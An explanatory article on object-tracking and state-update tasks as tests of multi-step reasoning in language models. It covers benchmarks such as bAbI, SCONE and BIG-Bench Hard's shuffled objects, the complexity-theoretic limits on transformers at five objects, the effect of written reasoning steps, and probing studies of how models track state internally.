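# Object-tracking and state-update tasks as tests of multi-step reasoning in language models

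## What a state-update task looks like and where the tests came from

State-update tasks are short artificial problems that test whether a language model can carry out a series of steps that depend on one another. Each problem describes a starting arrangement, such as which object is in which box, then lists operations that change it, and ends with a question about the result. Most adults could solve one with pencil and paper. The tasks are useful because a few lines of code can compute the arrangement after every operation, so a researcher can check each step of a model's working as well as its final answer.

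A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its input and output consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the text a user supplies is called the prompt. The network converts the text to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which reworks the output of the one before. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. Each pass produces one token, which is added to the text before the next pass begins.

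A given model has a fixed number of layers, so it matters whether the model writes anything down before it answers. If the reply opens with the answer (a direct answer), the model has to carry out all the operations within those layers. If it first writes out intermediate results (written steps, often called a chain of thought), later passes can use them. Interpreting a score also requires knowing the chance level, the accuracy that blind guessing would reach, which is 50% for heads or tails and about 14% for a choice among seven objects.

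### The three parts of a task, and one example

Every item has a starting state, some updates and a query. The state is the full arrangement at a given moment, and an update is one instruction that turns the current state into the next. Write s₀ for the starting state and u₁, …, uₖ for the updates, so that k is their number. Each state then comes from the one before it,

sᵢ = uᵢ(sᵢ₋₁),

and the query concerns sₖ, either the whole of it or one part. State tracking is the computation of sₖ. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, call k the "depth" of an item. Where the state concerns objects or people in a text, the usual name is entity tracking.

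Take four boxes that hold the objects A, B, C and D, and three swaps:

| Update | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | B | C | D |
| swap boxes 1 and 2 | B | A | C | D |
| swap boxes 2 and 3 | B | C | A | D |
| swap boxes 1 and 4 | D | C | A | B |

The states after the three swaps are BACD, BCAD and DCAB. A model that writes them down before answering produces a trace. If the query is the full order, the answer is DCAB, and the chance level is 1/24 because there are 24 possible orders. If the query is "what is in box 3?", the answer is A and the chance level is 1/4.

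A solver can also answer the query about box 3 by working backward from the final position, without tracking the other objects. The last swap involved boxes 1 and 4, so the object was already in box 3. The swap before that exchanged boxes 2 and 3, so it came from box 2, and the first swap brought it there from box 1, which held A at the start. This method follows one position through three updates (3, 3, 2, 1) and doesn't reveal where B, C and D are. A correct answer to a one-box query is therefore weak evidence that the solver ever worked out the full arrangement, DCAB. Asking for the full order means that working backward takes more work, since the solver must repeat the process for other boxes, but the method still works.

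Only one of the three swaps mentions box 3. A solver tempted to consider that swap alone will wrongly conclude that box 3 received whatever box 2 held at the start, and answer B. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, found this mistake when they read models' working on a harder swap task. The models ignored every exchange that did not involve the person named in the query.

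### The main formats

The swap format comes in several wordings. In Rezaee and colleagues' HandSwap task, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing. Each update names two people, who swap what they are holding. In their LinearWorld task, three people stand in a line, and each update names the people who change places. The query is whether one person is now to the left or the right of another, so chance accuracy is 50%.

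Kim and Schuster introduced the boxes format in 2023. An operation can put an object into a box, remove it, or move it to another box, and a box may end up with several objects or none. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives a typical pair of instructions: "Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the watch in Box 1." In the version that *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes, the text lists the contents of seven boxes, then one to twelve operations, and the model has to state what each box contains. The operations leave many boxes untouched. For those boxes, the model can answer correctly by retrieval, copying the contents from the opening description without tracking any changes. Researchers therefore separate the results by how many operations affected the box in question.

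A third format uses computer code, where the state is the variables' values and each assignment is an update. If a is 1 and b is 2, running a = b and then b = a leaves both variables at 2, because the first line overwrites the 1. A swap needs a third variable to keep the old value, so one swap in the boxes corresponds to three assignments in code.

Some tasks track running totals instead of objects. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives three people starting scores and then lists gains, losses and gifts. In one item, Leo starts with 15 points, James with 18 and Carol with 15. Carol gives Leo 2, Leo loses 2, Leo loses 3, and the model must work out Leo's total, which is 12. The three changes to Leo's score could come in any order without changing his total, but reordering swaps usually changes the result. This difference affects how hard each kind of update is to compute.

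### Why researchers chose such artificial material

A program can generate as many new items as needed, so a test does not have to use questions whose answers a model may have seen in training. The original set of coin-flip problems was not public, so Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) made 250 of their own to the same design for *Chain of Draft*. The program that generates an item also computes its answer, which leaves little room for dispute in scoring. The items also require almost no outside knowledge, so a model's failure cannot be due to a missing fact about chemistry or history.

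Length is the other attraction, because the experimenter can set it. Hou and colleagues' generator runs from 3 to 100 updates. Setting the number to zero is informative too, since the item then keeps its wording and its query but has nothing to track. Rezaee and colleagues used this as a check. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early chatbot years, answered 95% of the LinearWorld items correctly with no updates and 54% after a single swap, barely better than a coin toss. It could evidently read the question. The updating was what went wrong. (The check also caught an exception: the smallest model they tried, Llama 3 8B, scored 46% with no updates at all, so its later failures on that task say little about tracking.)

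### From bAbI to BIG-Bench Hard

The first widely used collection, bAbI, predates today's language models. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory, presented it as a set of twenty small question-answering tasks. The tasks were modeled on software tests, each of which isolates one piece of behavior. A simulation like an old text adventure moved a few characters around, had them pick up and drop objects, and printed a sentence for each event. Because the simulation tracked where everything was, it also supplied the correct answers. The simulated world had a vocabulary of about 150 words and typically contained four actors, six locations and three objects.

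Questions in the first three bAbI tasks require one, two and three facts, respectively. In the first task, Mary goes to the bathroom and later to the office, and the question is where she is, so the latest sentence about her is enough. The second asks where a football is after John has picked it up, which requires combining a fact about the ball with a fact about John. The third asks where an apple was before it was in the kitchen. After training on 1,000 questions per task, an LSTM (a standard network for sequences at the time) scored 50%, 20% and 20%. A memory network, which stores the sentences and looks up the relevant ones, scored 100%, 100% and 20%, helped by training data that marked which sentences mattered. It scored poorly on the third task because it could make only two lookups and the task needed three facts. With a variable number of lookups, it reached 100%.

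Weston and colleagues wrote that a learner that solves all twenty bAbI tasks is not necessarily close to full reasoning, but one that fails a task will probably fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. bAbI is still used as a small controlled testbed, for example in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025).

A year after bAbI, Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016) introduced tests with much less tidy language in *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections*. They generated sequences of states by program but paid crowdworkers to describe the changes in their own words. They collected between 4,400 and 5,000 examples in each of three small worlds, which later papers call SCONE. *Situated Mapping of Sequential Instructions to Actions with Single-step Reward Observation* (2018) gives the worlds' dimensions. Alchemy has seven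 beakers of colored chemicals to pour, drain and mix. Scene has ten positions, some occupied by people in colored shirts and hats, who enter, leave, move and trade hats. Tangrams has a row of up to five shapes to add, remove or swap.

Every SCONE example has a starting state, five instructions and a final state. The workers wrote instructions like "mix", "he moves back" and "repeat step 3", which can't be understood without the earlier steps. The system that Long and colleagues trained translated each instruction into a formal command, and an ordinary program executed the command to get the next state. SCONE was thus originally a test of understanding instructions. A language model that answers in text also has to update the state itself.

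The phrase "state tracking" became attached to written reasoning in 2022. The year before, Nye and colleagues had found that models predict the output of a Python program better if they first write out the intermediate results line by line. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) generalized the idea in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved examples in the prompt, with the working shown, and the model imitated the working. In one of their test problems, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others do not, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up.

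The coin-flip task has about the smallest state possible, two values, and PaLM 540B, Google's largest model of the time, already solved the short version with direct answers. Direct answering broke down when the test items had more potential flips than the examples in the prompt, and written steps restored much of the accuracy. The result also depended on who wrote the sample working. LaMDA 137B, an older Google model, scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's, against 50.0% with direct answers. The sample working in the paper counts the flips, notes whether the count is odd or even, and concludes from that. It is not really a trace, because a model could copy it faithfully without writing down the state of the coin halfway through.

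The best-known swap test came out of BIG-bench, a community collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In "tracking shuffled objects", a few people each have a book, a ball or a dance partner, pairs of them trade, and the query is what one person has at the end. In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues picked out 23 BIG-bench tasks and called the selection BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their criteria: among other things, a task needed a human baseline, at least 103 examples and a score that no model had yet raised above the average human rater's. Shuffled objects qualified, in versions with three, five and seven objects. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts 750 questions for the three together, out of 6,511 in the benchmark. (Some copies of the benchmark count each version as a task of its own, which is why *Effects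 of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) speaks of 27 tasks.)

Guessing gets 33%, 20% and 14% on the three versions, or about 22.5% on average. Because of the selection rule, models answering directly scored below the human average on every task in the set. Suzgun and colleagues found that when Codex, OpenAI's code model, wrote out its steps, it scored higher than the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks.

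In the shuffled objects task, the number of swaps equals the number of people, so a lower score on items with seven objects could come from the larger state or from the longer sequence. Rezaee and colleagues built HandSwap partly because they objected to the task's lack of variety in length. HandSwap always has three people and uses up to ten exchanges. On 50 sequences, GPT-3.5 scored 62% after one exchange with direct answers and 84% with written steps. After three exchanges it scored 25% and 39%, where guessing gives about 33%, so written steps helped that model track about one more exchange. The stronger Llama 3 70B gained far more from written steps on LinearWorld, where it scored 52% without them and 84% with them after ten swaps. GPT-4o had no room to improve there, since it scored 100% without written steps, and it scored 96% with them.

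### What became of the tests

By 2025, BIG-Bench Hard no longer separated the best models, which scored above 90% overall. Coin-flip tasks had also stopped separating them. On Xu and colleagues' four-person version, GPT-4o scored 73.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2% when they answered directly, but both scored 100% when they wrote out their steps, even when the prompt asked for at most five words per step.

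Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, responded with BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder, related task. Their new shuffled-objects task keeps the swaps but adds many that undo each other, as when two people trade and then trade back. It also labels some swaps, such as "Action 1", and much later repeats a swap but refers to it only by that label, so the solver has to go back and find out what it was. The team revised each task in the benchmark until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on it.

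Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 100% on the old shuffled-objects task and 9% on the new one. GPT-4o got 14%, DeepSeek R1 6%, and the best model tested, o3-mini at its high setting, 49.5%. Several models scored below the 14.3% expected from guessing, partly because of how they failed. Most of them updated the full state after every swap, and some ran out of room before reaching an answer, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did on a quarter of the problems. A better method would cancel pairs of swaps that undo each other and track only the rest. The fall from 100% to 9% therefore doesn't measure state tracking alone, since it also reflects the ability to sustain a long solution, the search for old labels and the choice of method. The scores date from early 2025, and every model in the comparison is now several generations old.

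In 2026, Hou and colleagues instead used short sequences of three to seven updates. The 18 models they tested together scored 31.7% when they had to reply with one number and 88.0% when the prompt told them to work step by step. Twelve of the 18 answered all 60 items correctly with written steps. GPT-5.2 did best without them, with 56 of 60 correct.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that tracking objects through numbered boxes is unlike the updating people do when they read. Earlier work with boxes had found this ability only in models with at least 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and heavy training on code. When short stories replaced the boxes, models with under a billion parameters could do it, and human readers made many errors. The wording of a task can evidently change the apparent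 size threshold by a factor of about ten, though a story may also offer cues that a list of boxes does not.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, also used the old shuffled-objects task to test whether programs meant to detect faulty reasoning really examine the reasoning. They replaced the final answer with the correct one in models' written solutions to this task and to problems from three other benchmarks, but left the reasoning unchanged. Many of the detectors became markedly better or worse at telling good solutions from bad.

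## Four kinds of update and how hard each is to compute

Updates that look equally simple can differ a good deal in how much computation they require. Mathematicians had worked out most of the relevant theory by the end of the 1980s. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) uses that theory to sort state-update tasks into four levels. Each level includes the ones above it in the table and corresponds to a way of assigning a value to a variable in a program.

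| Level | Example in code | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Write once (r-trivial) | let x = 4 | fixes a value for good |
| Overwrite (aperiodic) | x = 4, later x = 2 | replaces the old value with a stated one |
| Self-reference (soluble) | x = x + 3 | computes the new value from the variable's own old value |
| Swap or copy (general finite) | (x, y) = (y, x) | moves values between variables |

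The older tests fall at different levels. In a bAbI story, the sentence that sends Mary to the office overwrites her previous location. A coin flip is a self-reference with only two values, so a second flip undoes the first. Shuffled objects and HandSwap consist of swaps. A copy such as x = y also belongs in the last row, because a sequence of copies can produce a swap.

The same changes in state can be written with different kinds of update. If x is 4 and y is 9, a program can exchange their values with a swap, with the increments x = x + 5 and y = y − 5, or by stating the new values, x = 9 and y = 4. To build their benchmark, StateBench, Petty and colleagues generate a sequence of swaps and overwrites, then rewrite the swaps as increments or stated values. In the write-once version, every assignment repeats the variable's initial value. In the stated-value version, a solver only has to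 find the last assignment to x, which is close to retrieval. With increments, it has to combine every change since the last overwrite. With swaps, it also has to work out which variable's history to follow.

The levels also differ in sensitivity, which Petty and colleagues measured as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. The median was 8% for write-once and overwrite items, since a later assignment overwrites most earlier ones, and about 75% for the other two levels. They also measured short Python programs from CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, and found that the programs clustered at both extremes. They infer that the harder levels matter for real code. This evidence is suggestive, but the mathematical link between sensitivity and level holds for whole families of problems of growing length, and a single short program can be sensitive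 for other reasons.

### Monoids and their building blocks

The theory is about the changes that updates make, whatever the starting state. For each task, it considers the collection of all changes that the updates can produce, alone or in sequence, along with the change that does nothing. Performing one member after another always gives a member of the collection, and grouping makes no difference, so "a then b" followed by c has the same effect as a followed by "b then c". A collection with these properties is called a monoid. For a coin, it has two members, flip and leave alone. For swaps among three boxes, it has six, one for each order the contents can end up in.

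The word problem for a monoid is to find the single member that has the same effect as a given list of members. State tracking amounts to solving the word problem and applying the result to the starting state. A monoid is a group if every change in it can be undone. Swaps form a group, but overwrites don't, because x = 2 erases the previous value of x.

In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that every finite monoid breaks down into a cascade of simple parts, loosely as a whole number breaks down into primes. Each part responds to the incoming update and to the current state of the parts before it. Some parts are memory cells that hold the last thing written to them, with cells that accept only one write as a special case. Others are counters that return to zero after a prime number of steps. The rest are groups that cannot be split further and in which the order of updates matters.

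The four levels differ in the parts their tasks need. Write-once tasks need only the single-write cell, and overwrite tasks need only memory cells. Self-referential tasks also need the counters, and tasks at the general level also need the groups that cannot be split. The theorem suggests how to build a network that solves a task. If a few layers can simulate each part, stacking those layers in the order of the cascade gives a network for the whole task. The theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists but doesn't give a procedure for finding one, as Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*.

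### Order and grouping

For a running total such as Leo's score, a solver can collect all the changes and add them up. This suits a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, because its attention mechanism can average information from all earlier positions in the text at once. Liu and colleagues show that a single layer can track a coin this way. Attention adds up the flips, and the rest of the layer works out whether the total is odd or even.

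The result of a series of swaps can depend on their order, so counting how many times each swap occurs is not enough to find it. Suppose three boxes hold A, B and C. Swapping the contents of boxes 1 and 2 and then boxes 2 and 3 gives BAC and then BCA. Doing the same two swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB.

A task can depend on order and still be easy. Overwrites depend on order, but the solver only needs the last one. Liu and colleagues give a less obvious example, a character on a row of squares who moves left or right and stops at the walls. If the character starts at the left wall, "left, right" leaves it one square away, while "right, left" brings it back to the wall. Two transformer layers can still track the character for any row length and any number of moves.

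Even where order matters, grouping is free, and a solver can exploit that. The earlier example with four boxes swapped boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 4. Add a fourth swap, of boxes 3 and 4. Going one step at a time, ABCD becomes BACD, BCAD, DCAB and finally DCBA. The alternative is to combine the swaps in pairs before looking at the contents:

1. The first two swaps together send ABCD to BCAD. As a rule for any contents, box 1 takes what was in box 2, box 2 takes from box 3, box 3 takes from box 1, and box 4 keeps its own. Write this as 2314.
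2. The last two swaps together make the rule 4213. Neither pair needs the other's result, so a solver can work out both at the same time.
3. To combine the rules, read off the entries of 2314 in the order that 4213 prescribes: the fourth, second, first and third. This gives 4321, which turns ABCD into DCBA.

Eight swaps would take three rounds of this, combining four pairs, then two, then one. In general, k updates need about log₂ k rounds, which is 10 for 1,000 updates and 16 for 64,000. This still takes k − 1 combinations in total, but those within a round can be done at the same time. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out this scheme for any task with finitely many states, using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

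An ordinary program can use the same method. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, uses a language model to read each event and a register outside the model to combine them. The register stores each of the 120 rearrangements of five items as a whole number and combines two of them by looking up an entry in a 120-by-120 table. The register gives the same result whether it processes the events one after another or in parallel.

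### TC⁰, NC¹ and the limit at five objects

Ten rounds are far fewer than 1,000, but the number still grows with k, and a network has a fixed number of layers. Whether a fixed number of rounds could suffice for every length is a question about circuits, meaning networks of simple gates that turn input bits into output bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is roughly how long it takes to run when all the gates work in parallel.

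*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines TC⁰ as the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and switches on when enough of them are on, so it can count in one step. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The paper defines NC¹ as the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length. Combining updates in pairs also takes logarithmic depth. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, but it is not known whether NC¹ contains anything more.

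William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that transformers belong on the TC⁰ side, provided that the number of layers is fixed and the digit count of the numbers inside the network grows only logarithmically with input length. Each layer mostly computes weighted sums and applies simple functions to them. Threshold gates can reproduce these operations at a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers also requires only a fixed depth.

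A theorem David Barrington published in 1989 shows that composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC¹. This means that any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a long list of rearrangements of five objects, so a shallow method for composing the list would give a shallow method for every problem in NC¹.

Three boxes are enough to show how the rewriting works. The list of moves performs a rearrangement a, then another rearrangement b, then undoes a, then undoes b. If either a or b is missing, the other is done and then undone, so every object ends where it started. If both are present and their order matters, some objects end up in different boxes. For example, a could swap boxes 1 and 2, and b could swap boxes 2 and 3. Each swap undoes itself, so the list is a, b, a, b, and ABC passes through BAC, BCA and CBA to CAB. The list computes a logical AND, because the objects end up displaced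 only if both a and b are present.

Larger formulas require nesting, where the result of one such list serves as the a or b of another. With five objects, the nesting can continue to any depth, because two rotations through all five boxes, used as a and b, can produce another rotation of the same kind. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of about n² rearrangements, which is still polynomial. With three objects, a second level of nesting always puts everything back where it started, and with four, a third level does. A group in which enough levels of nesting always restore the starting arrangement is called soluble.

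Swaps of two objects can produce every rearrangement of five, so the theorem covers swap tasks. It still applies when the task asks about only one of the five boxes, because a rotation through all five moves every object, so any one of them is enough to determine the answer. Liu and colleagues state that a transformer with fixed depth, width polynomial in the length and logarithmic precision cannot track five swapped objects at all lengths unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

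The two classes are widely believed to differ, but nobody has proved it (*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, 2026). A proof still looked far off in June 2026. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, published that month, researchers could not show that any explicit problem lies beyond threshold circuits of more than a small constant depth, and they lacked strong results even at depth three.

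The limit on transformers at five objects should still be stated as conditional on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which seems to have been unproven as of early December 2026. The date matters because AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory later that year. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of theoretical computer science results from an internal OpenAI model, had 40 groups of papers on 7 October, and no title among them announces this separation. In November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹. Lee still treats TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as a conjecture in a paper dated 18 November. Fortnow's post of 3 December, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026),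 does not name the pair, but it concludes more generally that we have no real way to understand computation.

### Three or four objects

HandSwap and LinearWorld involve three people, and one version of the BIG-Bench Hard task has three objects. Swaps of three or four objects generate soluble groups, so the limit for five objects does not apply to any of these tests or to the four-box example above.

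With three boxes it is easy to see how the problem comes apart. Number the boxes 1 to 3. A swap of boxes i and j sends an object in box x to box i + j − x, where one adds or subtracts 3 as needed to get back to a number from 1 to 3. For the two boxes in the swap this is obvious, and it also leaves the third box alone. If the box numbers in three successive swaps add up to s₁, s₂ and s₃, the object ends in box

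s₃ − s₂ + s₁ − x.

Suppose the swaps are 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 1 with 3. The box numbers in each swap add up to 3, 5 and 4, so an object that starts in box 1 ends in box 4 − 5 + 3 − 1 = 1. Following the object by hand gives the same answer, since it moves to box 2, then to box 3, then back to box 1. The order matters only in whether each swap is at an odd or even place in the list. A solver can therefore add up the odd-placed sums and the even-placed sums separately and subtract, without computing any intermediate arrangement.

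Four boxes need one more stage. There are three ways to divide four boxes into two pairs, and every swap of two boxes exchanges two of these pairings and leaves the third alone. Tracking the pairings is therefore a three-object task. Once a solver knows them, only four arrangements remain possible, and two odd-or-even counters determine which is correct. With five objects, a solver can still separate out the odd-or-even count of swaps, but the process stops there because the remaining 60 rearrangements form a group that can't be divided further.

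For soluble tasks, some fixed depth is enough at every length. Liu and colleagues proved a version of this in 2022, and Petty and colleagues extend it to a stricter model in which a single network has to handle all lengths. Their construction uses eight layers for each counter, so three objects take 16 layers, for one counter that wraps at 2 and one that wraps at 3, and four objects take 32. These figures are upper limits for an idealized transformer, and someone may well find a shallower design. A depth independent of k need not be small, since combining 1,000 swaps in pairs takes only 10 rounds, compared with the 16 or 32 layers here.

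Soluble tasks can still be hard for real models. The positive result assumes numbers that gain digits as the input grows and an idealized attention that averages exactly over the best-matching positions. With fixed precision, standard attention can do only the write-once level, or somewhat more under certain ways of rounding. With fixed precision everywhere except in the averaging inside attention, it can do some of the overwrite level but not all of it. Actual models compute with a fixed number of bits, so on a long enough input they can fail even at tracking a coin. Even so, Barrington's theorem does not explain a failure on three or four objects.

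The same reasoning applies to some StateBench items. The items have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, and the benchmark labels every item with swaps "general finite", but swaps among two or four variables generate only solvable groups. The scratch variable the programs use for swapping doesn't change this, because every copy into or out of it overwrites a value, and at most four independent values remain. Only the items with 8 or 16 variables contain the kind of tracking the theorem covers.

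### Why the limit rules out no particular length

The theorem concerns a single network that must handle inputs of every length. For any fixed k, a large enough network can in principle do the computation. If each round of combining in pairs took two layers, a 32-layer network could complete 16 rounds, enough for 65,536 swaps of five objects with no written steps. Training may never produce such a network. But the five-object version of the BIG-Bench Hard task has five swaps and would take only three rounds, so the theorem does not explain why a model fails on it.

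In one of Lee's experiments, each event rearranged five items, and the model had to give the resulting state. With two events, Qwen3.8-27B got 3 of 100 problems right when it answered directly, typically repeating the latest event as though it were the new state. It got 96 of 100 right when it generated intermediate steps. Combining two rearrangements of five items amounts to looking up one entry in a table of 14,400, and no theorem rules out a network with billions of parameters doing this. Lee chose five items because of the complexity result, but says that the result does not establish the cause of errors on finite inputs.

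If the conjecture is true, any given transformer that answers directly will fail on five or more objects at some number of swaps, however well it was trained. The theory doesn't imply a particular number, so neither a failure at ten swaps nor a success at 1,000 would settle whether the limit exists.

### What written steps add

A model can get around its fixed depth by writing out steps, because later forward passes can build on them. If it writes down the full arrangement after every swap, each step only requires finding the latest arrangement and the next instruction, then applying the instruction to the arrangement. The number of passes grows with k while the depth needed for each step stays the same, so the chain of computation that depends on earlier results can become as long as the list of updates.

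In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can recognize every regular language if the number of written steps may grow in proportion to the input length. Regular languages are the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize, so they include the five-object problem and every other task in the four-level hierarchy. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, the gain is slight. The advantage over direct answers depends on conjectures like the one above, because if TC⁰ equaled NC¹, the five-object problem would no longer require written steps. The theorem also describes only what some transformer could do, and doesn't guarantee that a particular model writes down useful steps or relies on them.

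The reasoning has to get longer as the number of swaps grows. In Lee's documents, five people swap rooms 100, 300 or 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092, 9,037 and 27,661 reasoning tokens on them, or about 30 tokens per swap at each length, which is close to the proportional growth that the theory allows for. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 24 per swap on the shortest documents and 16 on the longest. A drop of that size is compatible with the theory because a model can combine several swaps within one pass and write less often, though the number of passes must still grow with k, but more slowly.

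### The level that separates architectures

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Whether it can track any number of swaps without writing out intermediate steps depends on how a single step can change that memory. Some well-known recurrent designs, including S4 and Mamba, allow only updates so simple that the whole sequence can be computed in parallel. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that these designs fall within TC⁰, as transformers do.

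Gated DeltaNet is a newer design whose memory is a table of numbers. Leaving aside a factor that lets the memory fade, each token multiplies the table by

I − βkkᵀ

and then writes in new content. Here I is the multiplication that changes nothing, k is a direction of length 1 that the network computes from the token, and β sets the strength. The effect is to multiply whatever the memory holds along k by 1 − β and to leave the rest alone. When β lies between 0 and 1, the step can preserve or erase. When β may go up to 2, the factor 1 − β (an eigenvalue, in the terms of linear algebra) can reach −1, and the step can reverse a direction. That is enough for a swap. For two entries of the memory, with β = 2 and k pointing along (1, −1), the multiplication exchanges the entries exactly.

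In theory, this small change in the permitted range has a large effect. With negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet can solve the word problem for every finite monoid, even with fixed-precision numbers. Petty and colleagues prove that without them it can still do everything at the overwrite level and some tasks that involve counting. The counting was surprising because an earlier result, which assumed exact arithmetic, had ruled out even telling odd from even. The new construction relies on rounding to keep apart two values that the memory alternates between. It is still unknown how much of the soluble level the model can handle without negative eigenvalues.

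If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the general finite level is thus the first at which a recurrent network with negative eigenvalues can compute updates that a transformer answering directly cannot. When Petty and colleagues trained small models of each type on StateBench, the transformers did not fully learn the swaps even at the lengths they had trained on. The recurrent models did, and those with negative eigenvalues kept working up to roughly ten times the training length.

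## How models find the answer without writing steps

Complexity theory describes limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, but it doesn't show which method a trained model uses when it answers correctly without writing steps. In the earlier example with four boxes, there are at least three ways to find that box 3 contains A. A solver could update the whole arrangement after every swap, combine the swaps in pairs, or trace box 3 backward to its starting contents. All three methods produce the same answer, so researchers have to examine the network's internal computations to tell which one it used.

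At every layer, the network holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Each layer also has attention heads, which copy information from one token's hidden state to another's. In GPT, Llama and most other current models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones.

### Probes and implicit world states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a model's hidden state. For each possible answer, it multiplies the numbers in the hidden state by learned weights and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. To test whether hidden states encode the contents of box 3, a researcher collects them from many items, labels each with the true contents, trains the probe on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. The probe can also learn the task itself, so its accuracy means little without a comparison,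 such as the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes to argue that language models represent the situation a text describes and update that representation as the text goes on. They worked with BART and T5, which read their input in both directions, so their representations of early words can include information from later sentences. In their version of SCONE's Alchemy task, the text lists the contents of each beaker and then gives the instructions. They tried to predict each beaker's final contents using only the model's representations of the words that had introduced that beaker.

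With T5, the probe was right for 75.5% of beakers, but assuming no change would already have been right for 62.7%. It recovered the full state, with every beaker correct, in 14.3% of cases. It did better in TextWorld, a simulated text adventure, where it recovered 53.8% of full states.

In their other experiment, they changed T5's hidden states. They took two texts that began the same way but ended with different beakers being emptied, the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They then copied the second beaker's hidden states from the second text into the first. This produced a situation that neither text had described, in which both beakers were empty. After the change, 75% of the next instructions T5 suggested made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% when the hidden states weren't mixed.

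Kim and Schuster narrowed this claim in 2023 by showing that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. The copying experiment is harder to dismiss, and it is good evidence that the models registered that a beaker was now empty. But each beaker in it had undergone only one update, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models could work through several changes to the same beaker.

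### How a model looks up what is in a box

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) notes that in its own and similar studies of code, the model's remaining layers may be unable to recover an answer from a hidden state even when an outside tool can.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, saves the hidden states from the first run and pastes some of them into the second. If the second run then produces the first input's answer, the pasted states carried information that the model relied on. Swapping the beaker descriptions was an early version of this method. By patching attention heads and the connections between them, researchers can identify a small set of parts that does the computation,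 called a circuit. To check a circuit, they replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average over many inputs and see whether the model still answers correctly.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found such a circuit in Llama-7B for the boxes format with seven boxes and no operations. This version tests only retrieval, which requires binding, or connecting each object with the right box. A circuit of 72 attention heads scored 66%, the same as the full model, compared with 14% for guessing.

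Suppose the text reads "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and the query is about Box Q. Some attention heads match the Q in the query with the earlier Q and pass on that clause's position in the list, which is second. The last group of heads uses this position to find the second object, "computer", and copy it. The word "computer" isn't passed along until this final step.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes two ways models can find the answer besides using position. They can find the clause that contains the queried word, or follow a pointer that leads directly to the object. All of these methods let a model answer correctly about any box that no operation has affected. Updates make the task harder because the clause that introduced a box may no longer be true.

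### Models trained to combine rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models only on updates. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three objects, and another million for five objects, and trained the models to give the current order after every update. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. The model's input contained the updates but none of its earlier answers, so it gave each answer without writing intermediate steps.

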